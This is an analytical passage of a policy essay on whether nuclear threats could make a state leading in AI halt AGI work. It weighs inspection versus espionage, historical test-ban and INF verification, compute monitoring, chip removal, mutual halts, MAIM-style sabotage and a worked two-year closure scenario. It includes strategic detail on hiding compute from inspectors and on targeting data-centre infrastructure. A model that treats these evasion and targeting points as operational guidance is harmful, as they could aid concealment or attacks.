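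A deal has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that the rival must have a high enough chance of detecting cheating to deter it, which sets a minimum level of access. The security requirement is that inspectors must not learn so much that the rival would gain more by breaking the deal and attacking than by keeping it, which sets a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal is possible, even though both states would prefer one to an arms race.

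The problem disappears when a rival can see enough from outside, because the deal then needs no inspectors. It would also disappear if inspectors learned nothing of military value. Coe and Vaynman show that the two states could then always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because enough access would expose any cheating at once. It is doubtful that access could do this for AI, since no amount of it would reveal every copy of a model.

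The payoff model can show the same conflict. Inspectors raise d, the chance that a cheat is punished. But they also raise q, the chance that an honest target is punished, because a coercer that knows where to strike is more tempted to do so. Admitting inspectors adds the same risk for a cheat, so d includes it too. The table uses three hypothetical levels of access and keeps the original values for everything else.

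| Access | d | q | Defy openly | Cheat | Comply | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inspectors | 0.10 | 0.05 | −15 | +2 | −5 | Cheat |
| Limited | 0.25 | 0.10 | −15 | −13 | −10 | Comply |
| Anywhere, at any time | 0.45 | 0.20 | −15 | −33 | −20 | Defy openly |

Unlimited access makes cheating hopeless, but it also makes compliance so dangerous that the target would rather refuse the demand. Limited access works here only because it reveals little. If it raised q to 0.16 and d to 0.31, compliance would be worth −16, slightly worse than open defiance, and none of the three levels of access would produce a halt.

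The severity of the conflict depends on what inspectors have to check and what else is nearby. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on turning it into weapons. A few large, slow plants produce the material, but engineers could quickly build the weapons at any of many military bases. Similarly, inspectors could check a ban on huge training runs at a small number of mostly commercial sites, but checking a ban on research would require entering far more buildings.

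### Evidence from earlier arms talks

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them and the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian planes to bombers, and conscription let a government expand its army fast, so limits on these forces would have required close inspection.

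Such inspection was feasible. Allied officials had supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War, and both Britain and France thought it had worked. But Britain would not accept inspection at home. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries didn't know. If France found out, it might stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. A state leading in AI could have a similar worry if its lead was smaller than its rivals believed.

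The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on an arms freeze in 1964 but later reached a similar agreement, SALT I. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to satellites, which let each side count the other's missiles without inspectors. Intermediate-range missiles were harder to count because they were small and mobile. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms.

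The two sides eventually agreed on narrower inspections in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. At one missile factory, inspectors could use a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

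These cases, along with Iraq's suspicion that inspectors were spies, show that the problem is real and that officials took it seriously, but not how often it decides the outcome. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of world military spending over two centuries, but this figure doesn't measure how many negotiations failed because of the problem. Politics also affects how much inspection a state will accept. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, scored treaties by how intensively they verify compliance and found several outliers that politics explained better than risk did. Vaynman (2026) argues in a later book that states that expect deception sometimes take a calculated risk on intensive verification when domestic change makes a rival's behaviour uncertain.

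### When the inspector is making the threat

In arms control between equals, each side usually inspects the other. Vaynman notes in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) that American and Soviet inspection teams routinely gathered intelligence and that both governments quietly accepted this. Under an ultimatum, only the target would open its sites, and the inspectors would come from a state that had already said it might attack.

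A deal is possible even when only one state is inspected. Coe and Vaynman's main model has only one inspected state, and they get similar results when both states can arm and admit inspectors. The prospects for a deal depend on how much military advantage the coercer would gain from inspecting.

Some of that advantage would come from knowing where things are. Vaynman points out that a list of military bases for inspection is also a list of targets, whatever inspection method is used. A list of data centres, with their chip counts and power supplies, would have the same problem. It would be more useful for a limited attack than for an all-out nuclear one, since a coercer can destroy a city without knowing where its transformers are. If the coercer learned that it could cripple the leader's AI programme by sabotaging a dozen substations, it could punish the leader with less risk of nuclear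 war and might be more willing to do so.

Satellites have already revealed part of this list. Vaynman argues that declaring a base does a state little harm once anyone can buy a picture of it, and the same is true of the largest data centres. Declaring smaller sites would give away more. Pictures also don't show which building handles intelligence work, or which piece of equipment would take longest to replace.

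The inspectors would also come from a state that is behind in AI. If they read the leader's training code, they could take home the methods that put it ahead. A coercer that was still developing AI could then overtake the leader sooner than if the leader had only halted.

The leader could try to keep inspectors out of its military data centres. The 2015 agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants, but Coe and Vaynman say it did not do the same for military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. They think access to those bases would have helped the United States choose targets, and that Iran might have refused any deal that included it. This compromise would leave a larger gap for AI. The sites the leader most wanted to protect would also be the best places to cheat, because a military data centre with enough chips could train a frontier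 model.

### How doubt leads to demands for more access

In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, argues that these problems make each other worse. He imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size. Each country restricts what the other can see because it fears spying. The restrictions leave doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement use to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more access, which increases the fear of spying.

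Better technology may not solve this problem. Software that can find a forbidden training run in a set of records may also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are. The inspected state also has to consider what its rival might learn from the same records in ten years with better software.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) estimates how much hidden computation of any kind power readings can rule out, and how much more inspectors can rule out with greater access. Using measurements from Nvidia A100 chips, the study found that power readings alone ruled out very little. In the worst case, a cheat could hide computation equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. Under the strictest conditions, with inspectors able to re-run the declared work, the figure fell to 0.059. At a site with 100,000 chips, that would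 still leave room to hide the work of about 5,900. Re-running the declared work also requires someone to have the leader's code and data.

### Three inspections or seven

Daley's historical example is the failure to ban all nuclear tests in 1963. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Daley says each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept rather than a technical expert's figure.

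The negotiating record suggests that science influenced the number of inspections the United States asked for more than Daley implies. In a letter reproduced in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963), the American negotiator Arthur Dean described a formula that allowed one inspection for every five unidentified tremors. Soviet scientists had counted no more than 60 of these a year in their country, which gave 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were many more, and the formula allowed up to 20 inspections for 100 tremors. In November 1962 Dean told the Soviets that new research had reduced the number required to around eight or ten. By February 1963 the United States was asking for seven, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*.

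Scientists could measure tremors and improve their instruments, but they could not prove by measurement that checking one tremor in five was enough. The Soviets rejected the formula altogether. In 1961 they had withdrawn an offer of three inspections, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

Dean also thought that a small quota would be worth less than it seemed. If the United States had only two or three inspections a year, it could never risk running out, so in practice it would have only one. A coercer with a few surprise inspections of suspected data centres would have the same reason to save them.

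In the end, the two governments excluded underground tests from the 1963 treaty, which removed the need for the inspections that worried Moscow. A coercer could similarly limit its demand to work it can observe from outside, such as training at giant data centres. But the treaty let both countries keep testing weapons underground, and a narrow AI demand would likewise leave the target free to continue smaller projects.

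### Who decides what is adequate

Daley takes a broader point from Nancy Gallagher, whose *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990) covers these disputes. Experts can estimate what an instrument will miss and how often it will raise a false alarm, but politicians decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and they can exploit real uncertainty. For example, a state could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences of getting caught.

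Some objections that sound technical may have other motives. In *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*, former agency staff member Goodby recalls that by April 1963 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed any test ban treaty that didn't let the United States legally test nuclear weapons below some threshold. Perfect verification would not have removed that objection.

In the 1980s the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze said adequate verification should let the United States detect any militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side its benefit, according to New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*. To apply this rule to AI, governments would need to know how large a secret project must be to matter and how much time they would have to respond. A coercer that thought AGI would decide the balance of power might treat even a small project as significant, and then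 no practical verification system would satisfy it.

Daley assumes that both states want limited monitoring and that neither expects a small lead to become permanent. A state threatening nuclear war over AGI probably does expect a small lead to become permanent. It would also set the standard of proof for its rival while admitting no inspectors itself. In the INF talks, the United States reduced its demands once it considered what Soviet inspectors would see in American factories. A coercer that exempted itself from inspection would lack that reason to moderate its demands, so the cycle Daley describes could be harder to stop.

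### Limiting what inspectors learn

Neutral inspectors could in principle see everything and tell the coercer only whether the target was complying, but both governments would have to trust them. Coe and Vaynman note that the coercer might suspect the inspectors of concealing violations, while the target might expect the coercer's spies to infiltrate the inspection team, as the CIA reportedly did with UN inspectors in Iraq. Vaynman adds that even a host that controls where inspectors go can't establish what they remember.

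An instrument can reveal less about a site than a human inspector would. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors had to distinguish banned SS-20 missiles from permitted SS-25s, which looked identical from outside. They used a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The closest equivalent for AI might be a sealed meter that reports only whether a site's power use matches the pattern of a training run, but researchers have tested this kind of detection only in simulation.

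Both sides would also need to know that the meter wasn't recording anything else. Vaynman calls this demonstrable control and suggests that old, well-understood technology makes it easier to achieve. AI makes it harder, because a state is unlikely to reveal how its best analytical software works. A hundred sites that each reported only yes or no every hour would still produce 876,000 answers a year, and Daley warns that a series of such reports could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments.

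A zero-knowledge proof uses cryptography to show that a claim is true without revealing the information behind it. A leader might use one to show that its recorded training runs stayed under a limit, without handing over the model. The proof would not cover chips missing from the records. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) also cites theoretical limits on how efficiently anyone can check certain kinds of computation, even when none of the data is secret. Daley describes recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but this doesn't show that the methods would protect a whole inspection system against a hostile state.

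The two governments could build monitoring equipment together, though each would worry about what the other had hidden in the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites a survey that found no single technique can rule out tampering by a capable opponent. The paper's own device, which computes hashes of a data centre's traffic, avoids this problem because it needs no processor that both sides must trust. Optical splitters give the leader a copy of every signal sent to the inspectors, so the leader can check that only hashes are sent. Both sides also help generate the device's random numbers, so neither can use them to hide a message.

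A demonstration model would cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months, plus inexpensive parts, according to the paper. The device would need guards to stop data leaving the building by another route, and a separate secure computing centre to check the records behind the hashes.

Joint testing of inspection methods could begin before any agreement. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley proposes much shorter rounds of tests for AI, perhaps starting unofficially, to measure how much each method detects and how much information it leaks. An ultimatum with a deadline of a few months would leave little time for these tests.

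A leader could prepare without its rival's help by separating its sites. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres away from other data centres and sensitive military installations, so that inspectors see fewer unrelated secrets. Separation would not hide the sites' locations from a coercer, and moving work out of existing buildings would take years. A leader that had not started before it was threatened would have to either admit inspectors to sites that still mixed military and commercial work, or refuse them and appear to be cheating.

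## Whether threats can work when compliance cannot be proved

A state leading in AI can show inspectors that its data centers are idle, but it cannot prove that it has no hidden chips, no saved copy of its best model and no small team still looking for better methods. If a threat works only when the target can prove that it has complied, a threat to make a state abandon AGI will fail.

### The case that threats must fail

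A leader that stops gives up something valuable and gets only safety in return. If the coercer can't tell a real halt from a fake one, it will suspect an honest leader as much as a cheat, so the honest leader stops without becoming safe. The coercer is no better off, because it still fears that its rival is building AGI in secret. It therefore keeps its missiles ready, spies harder and adds demands. The leader then concludes that stopping has changed nothing, as Iraq did in the 1990s after secretly disarming.

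People who want limits on AI accept much of this argument. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call a moratorium without verification "toothless". Delaney writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that rivals who can't be confident in each other's compliance each come under pressure to break the deal first.

But the argument equates a lack of proof with a lack of evidence. In the payoff model, the leader complies if cheating is sufficiently more likely to be punished than stopping. When the punishment is severe, a difference of a few percentage points in that likelihood can be enough. The coercer therefore needs either a demand that makes cheating at least somewhat distinguishable from compliance, or a way to make the threat work when the two look the same.

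### Demanding something visible

The coercer could ask for less than abandonment. It could name the leader's largest training sites and demand that they close for a fixed period. Satellites would show whether the cooling systems were running, so the coercer could check compliance without reading any code.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) recommends a similar shift for deterrence, with the line drawn at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres, because a foreign government can monitor both. A line based on what an AI system can do is much harder to police, because even developers often can't predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and they can keep improving it after training.

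A fixed term also makes the coercer's promise easier to believe. The coercer has to keep its word for two years instead of indefinitely, and the leader keeps its chips and staff in case the coercer breaks its promise. But a demand limited to visible activity can leave much of a program untouched. South Africa, for example, kept its promise not to test a nuclear weapon but went on building bombs.

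A delay may be too small a gain to make a nuclear threat credible. The leading state might give way because closing a few sites is a small concession, or it might refuse because it doesn't believe anyone would risk nuclear war over them. The coercer could threaten something milder, such as sanctions, but the leading state would then have less reason to comply.

The value of a delay also depends on how the coercer uses it. The coercer could try to catch up in AI, but making its nuclear forces harder to disable would alarm the leader less. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats a short pause as a way to gain time for diplomacy and better verification, but leaves open how long these would take.

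### Removing the chips

A closed site full of working chips can reopen within days. A coercer that wanted more warning could demand that the leader destroy its chips or send them abroad. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if governments decommissioned the existing chips and the supply chain behind them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. The paper's draft treaty lets countries keep the chips so that people can go on using today's AI, and the paper accepts that a country could then break the treaty and resume development sooner.

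Removing the leader's chips without also cutting off its supply of new ones would gain much less time. Suppose the leader gives up a million H100s and its suppliers can deliver 100,000 chips a month. The leader could replace the lost chips in ten months, or in four if each new chip does the work of 2.5 old ones. The coercer would therefore need the few countries with advanced chip factories to stop supplying the leader. Some of them may be the leader's allies, and they would have to do this because a rival had threatened it. If they kept supplying the coercer, they would be helping it take the lead.

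The chips could instead go into sealed storage in a third country, which would return them if the coercer attacked or made new demands. Unlike destroying the chips, this would give the coercer a reason to keep its promise. Libya let the United States, one of its coercers, take its centrifuge equipment, but a leader in AI would be very unlikely to ship its best chips to the rival it was trying to stay ahead of. A neutral custodian would have to resist pressure from two nuclear powers and the temptation to use the chips itself. The stored chips would also become outdated. If performance per watt keeps improving by a factor of 1.6 a year, new chips will be about 2.6 times as efficient as the stored ones after two years.

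Physically removing the leader's chips makes a halt more believable because the leader can't easily reverse it. But it also makes the leader more dependent on the coercer's promise. If the coercer breaks that promise, the leader can't respond by switching the chips back on, and it may be overtaken before it can replace them.

Inspectors can count only the chips that a state hands over, and the ones it hides matter more as the known stock shrinks. A secret cluster of 30,000 H100s adds little to a leader's three million, but it might be the most powerful AI project in the world if every large data centre had closed.

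### Halting on both sides

Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint makes sense for a state only if it is confident enough that its rival is also constrained. The state making the threat could provide some of that confidence by closing its own sites and letting the leading state inspect them, so that neither could openly overtake the other.

Katzke and Futerman give illustrative payoffs for such a bargain. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A state should then hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than one in nine. The threshold is low because Katzke and Futerman think that even the winner of a race would face a serious risk of war, of losing control of its AI and of losing its democracy. A government that expected to win safely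 would value racing alone more highly. If it put that value at 9 instead of 2, it should hold back only if it thought its rival more likely than not to do the same.

In AI Prospects' *Coercive Cooperation*, Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about advanced technology, proposes using pressure to push a rival towards a bargain that would benefit both sides but that distrust, institutional habit or ignorance prevents it from choosing. He scores mutual cooperation at 95 for each side, and domination at 100 for the winner and −100 for the loser. An arms race is a gamble between dominating and being dominated.

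On those figures, a state that was certain of its rival's cooperation would still gain slightly by trying to dominate it. Drexler answers that no state willingly accepts subordination, so the payoff of 100 is not realistically available. Inspection could also remove the temptation. Suppose that a state caught cheating ends up in the arms race, a gamble worth zero on average. Any chance of detection above 5 percent would make cheating worth less than cooperating. If cooperation were worth only 50, the chance of detection would have to exceed 50 percent.

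Drexler prefers warnings to threats, a distinction he takes from Schelling. A threat commits a state to doing something costly that it might otherwise avoid, whereas a warning describes what it would do anyway. For example, "If you keep racing, we will arm too" is a warning, while "If you keep racing, we will destroy your cities" is a threat unless the speaker would prefer nuclear war to coming second. Drexler also thinks the rival should be welcome to apply the same kind of pressure in return.

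However, he wants states to redirect AI development towards defensive weapons and verification rather than halt it, and he expects advanced AI to do much of this work. A state that had given up AGI might not have the tools his plan requires.

Whether a mutual halt is still coercion depends on why the leader accepts it. If the leader would have refused without the threat, the coercer has used compellence and added its own restraint as an inducement. If the leader would have agreed anyway, the threat was unnecessary and may have made the leader less willing to admit inspectors. The coercer can't know which is true until it offers a mutual halt without a threat. Delaney thinks a state frightened enough to attack its rival's AI projects would probably also be willing to limit its own.

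A mutual halt preserves the leader's advantage, which is a serious drawback for the coercer. This may not matter if the coercer mainly fears that somebody will lose control of AGI, but if it fears domination, the halt leaves in place the situation that frightened it. The leader could try to ease that fear. Delaney suggests that the United States could write into the rules its AI models follow that they must not help it overthrow foreign governments, but doubts that it would constrain itself that much.

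A halt by only two states may not be enough, either. *An International Agreement* estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* considers whether the leader should stop first, to show that it is serious, or both should stop together. With a six-month lead, the leader could stop first for a few months without losing its lead, while inspectors began work in the other state.

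### Stopping the work by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a form of deterrence that they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If a state feared a rival's project, it would disrupt that project, starting with covert interference in training and escalating to open cyberattacks and then physical strikes on data centres. This seems to avoid the problem of compliance, because a saboteur doesn't need the rival's agreement. Under the proposal, states would also use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, some carried out with AI, and eventually a shared ability to switch projects off.

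MIRI considers it circular to use threats to obtain transparency. A state is supposed to obtain transparency by threatening to respond when its rival crosses a line, but it needs transparency to know when that has happened. It could instead threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI, such as power stations, until the rival let inspectors in. That would be blackmail, which states have reason to resist, and MIRI says anything learned this way would need the utmost scrutiny. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the observation problem is also larger than the MAIM proposal allows for.

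Delaney breaks the proposal into three claims, using the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, though the roles could be reversed. The probability for each claim assumes that the claims above it are true.

| Claim | Delaney's probability | Main reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | About 70% | Nuclear deterrence might survive superintelligence |
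| China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% | China may fear retaliation, hope to catch up, or see no clear moment to act |
| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | About 60% | It may think China is bluffing, or move its work to protected or scattered sites |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 25 percent chance of a delay of six months or more, not of a lasting halt. The probabilities are one researcher's judgements. Delaney adds that the arrangement would last for years only with good verification, since otherwise one side might try to build superintelligence in secret.

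Because there is no clear moment to act, a leader could expand its data centres gradually without ever giving its rival an obvious reason to attack. Delaney points out that uncertainty can also deter, and that small attacks can show the leader where the limits are. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) make the same reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They propose one fairly specific limit, on large numbers of AI systems designing their successors without human involvement, and expect governments to refine it through discussion.

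Sabotage may also be hard to carry out. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a state can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. It can also deter the saboteur, as the United States tried to do in 2018 when it said it might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. In the war games that MIRI describes, the two countries commonly sabotage each other's AI projects but continue their own more slowly.

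Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, which would further weaken threats of sabotage. But if AI projects become very hard to sabotage, by cyberattack or otherwise, only the threat of missiles remains, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. A lagging nuclear state might therefore turn to an ultimatum because sabotage had stopped working.

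Sabotage could work without coercive assurance only if it reliably ended the work, because the leader's beliefs would then not matter. If sabotage only delays the work, the saboteur has to persuade the leader not to start again. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND that a state which halts its programme loses about as much as one whose rival sabotages it. Suppose success is worth 15 to the leader, as in the payoff model, and sabotage stops the project 80 percent of the time. Trying is then worth 3, before subtracting what the leader spends on the attempt, and stopping is worth nothing. The leader has no reason to stop unless it would have to spend more than 3 on the attempt.

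Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful even against a leader that won't stop, because it can steer the leader away from the riskiest methods and force it to spend money on defences. That is a reasonable argument for sabotage, but slowing a rival down is a different aim from getting it to give up.

To get the leader to give up, the saboteur would have to threaten further harm and convince the leader that the harm would end if the work did. Covert sabotage makes that promise very hard to believe. Hendrycks and Khoja count it as a strength of MAIM that it works even when nobody knows who carried out the sabotage. But if a leader stopped its frontier work and then lost a cooling plant, it couldn't tell whether the cause was an accident or a broken promise. The saboteur also couldn't prove that it had removed all its malicious software, just as the leader couldn't prove that it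 had deleted every copy of a model.

### Accepting some doubt

Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks perfect verification is impossible for AI. She would aim to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that states choose to comply. She would also want governments to agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, that would trigger a slowdown before anyone reached the dangerous capability.

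States have signed arms agreements on these terms, including the INF Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. Soviet cheating on the convention did not leave the United States defenseless, because American nuclear weapons could still deter a biological attack.

Doubt about whether the leader has halted would not by itself make an attack sensible, because the leader could strike back. Suppose that nuclear war would be 60 percent as bad for the coercer as domination by a rival with AGI, and that an attack would reliably prevent that domination. Attacking then makes sense only if the coercer thinks domination is more than 60 percent likely. If the leader openly refused to stop, the coercer might raise its estimate to 80 percent. In the earlier inspection example, a clean report left a 16 percent chance that the leader was cheating, and the chance that it was cheating and would achieve domination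 must be lower still. This coercer would therefore carry out its threat against a leader that refused, but not against one that had apparently stopped, even if it never lost its suspicions.

The coercer can also avoid acting on weak evidence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests a second round of checks, slower and more expensive but more reliable, only after the first raises an alarm. In the inspection example, 28 percent of alarms were for honest states. If a second, independent check caught 90 percent of the cheats flagged by the first and wrongly accused 5 percent of the honest states flagged, only about 2 percent of the states that failed both checks would be honest.

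A leader that knows how much doubt the coercer will tolerate may cheat up to that point, so the coercer should trust a clean report less than the calculation implies. Some coercers would also tolerate very little doubt. If a government thought domination ten times worse than nuclear war, it would attack at any risk above 10 percent, so it might attack even after a clean report. The bargain works only if the coercer fears domination enough to carry out its threat but fears war enough to live with uncertainty. The leader would have to judge which kind of coercer it faced, and a government that wanted its threat believed would have reason to look less cautious than it was.

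Mazarr would replace the threat with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects, and would have both countries protect themselves by becoming more resilient. He accepts that they trust each other too little to rely on promises alone. Some of the measures he suggests, such as hiding and dispersing AI facilities, would also make a later halt harder to verify.

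### A hypothetical two-year closure

Suppose a leader owns AI chips equal to three million H100s, and its ten largest training sites hold 60 percent of them. A nuclear-armed rival six months behind demands that those ten sites close for two years and promises not to attack if they do. The leader agrees, and its smaller sites, with the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s, stay open. All these figures are invented.

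The table shows each side's capacity to train new models, where 1 is the leader's capacity just before the closure. The figures assume that neither side adds chips and that better methods triple what each chip can achieve every year.

| Time | Leader | Coercer, if it keeps all its sites open | Coercer, if it also closes 60 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the closure | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 months | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
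| 1 year | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Just before expiry | 3.6 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Just after expiry | 9.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

At three months, the coercer can see by satellite that all ten sites are cold. It can't see what the smaller sites are doing, and they are easily large enough for frontier work. A run of 10^26 FLOP, using about 2 percent of the chips still available to the leader, could be nearly finished. That run would not violate the coercer's demand, which was only that the ten sites close. The leader can see that the coercer has not attacked. It can also watch whether the coercer's nuclear forces have returned to normal readiness and whether the coercer is building its own data centres.

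The most likely dispute at this stage is over moving chips. If the leader trucks chips out of a closed site for safekeeping, the coercer may think they are going to a secret project. The terms could avoid this by keeping the chips in place under seals and cameras, though the leader would then have to let someone in to install them.

After a year the sites are still cold, so the coercer has excellent evidence that the leader has complied. But because methods have improved, the leader's remaining chips can now do more than its whole stock could before the closure. At the assumed rate of progress, losing 60 percent of its chips sets the leader back by ten months, however long the sites stay shut. The setback would be about six months if methods improved sixfold a year, and about two years if they improved 1.57-fold. If the leader releases a model better than any it had before, the coercer might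 accuse it of cheating even though it kept to the terms.

The leader also has reason for alarm if the coercer kept its own sites open, because the coercer reached the leader's old capacity after six months, while the leader needed ten months to get back to it. Hiding a cluster of 30,000 chips would gain the leader little, since it would add only 2.5 percent to the capacity it may use openly. The leader has a much stronger reason to build an eleventh large site, because the demand covered only ten. The coercer would see the construction and have to decide whether to threaten war over a site it had not forbidden.

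The most dangerous point is probably when the terms expire. On the day the ten sites reopen, the leader's capacity jumps from 3.6 to 9, and a coercer that had been ahead falls behind. The coercer can foresee this, so it will be tempted to renew the ultimatum a few weeks earlier or to strike while the sites are still closed. A leader that expects either may restart early or begin moving chips, which will look like cheating. The terms could make the increase gradual by letting one site reopen every five weeks during the second year, but the coercer would then get less delay for the risk it had taken.

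If the coercer closed the same share of its own capacity, each side would lose ten months and the leader would keep the six-month lead it had when the threat was made. Reopening would be less alarming, because both would recover at the same time. The coercer would have gained time to protect its submarines and command networks, or to negotiate a more lasting agreement. But it still would not know whether the leader had run a secret project during the two years.
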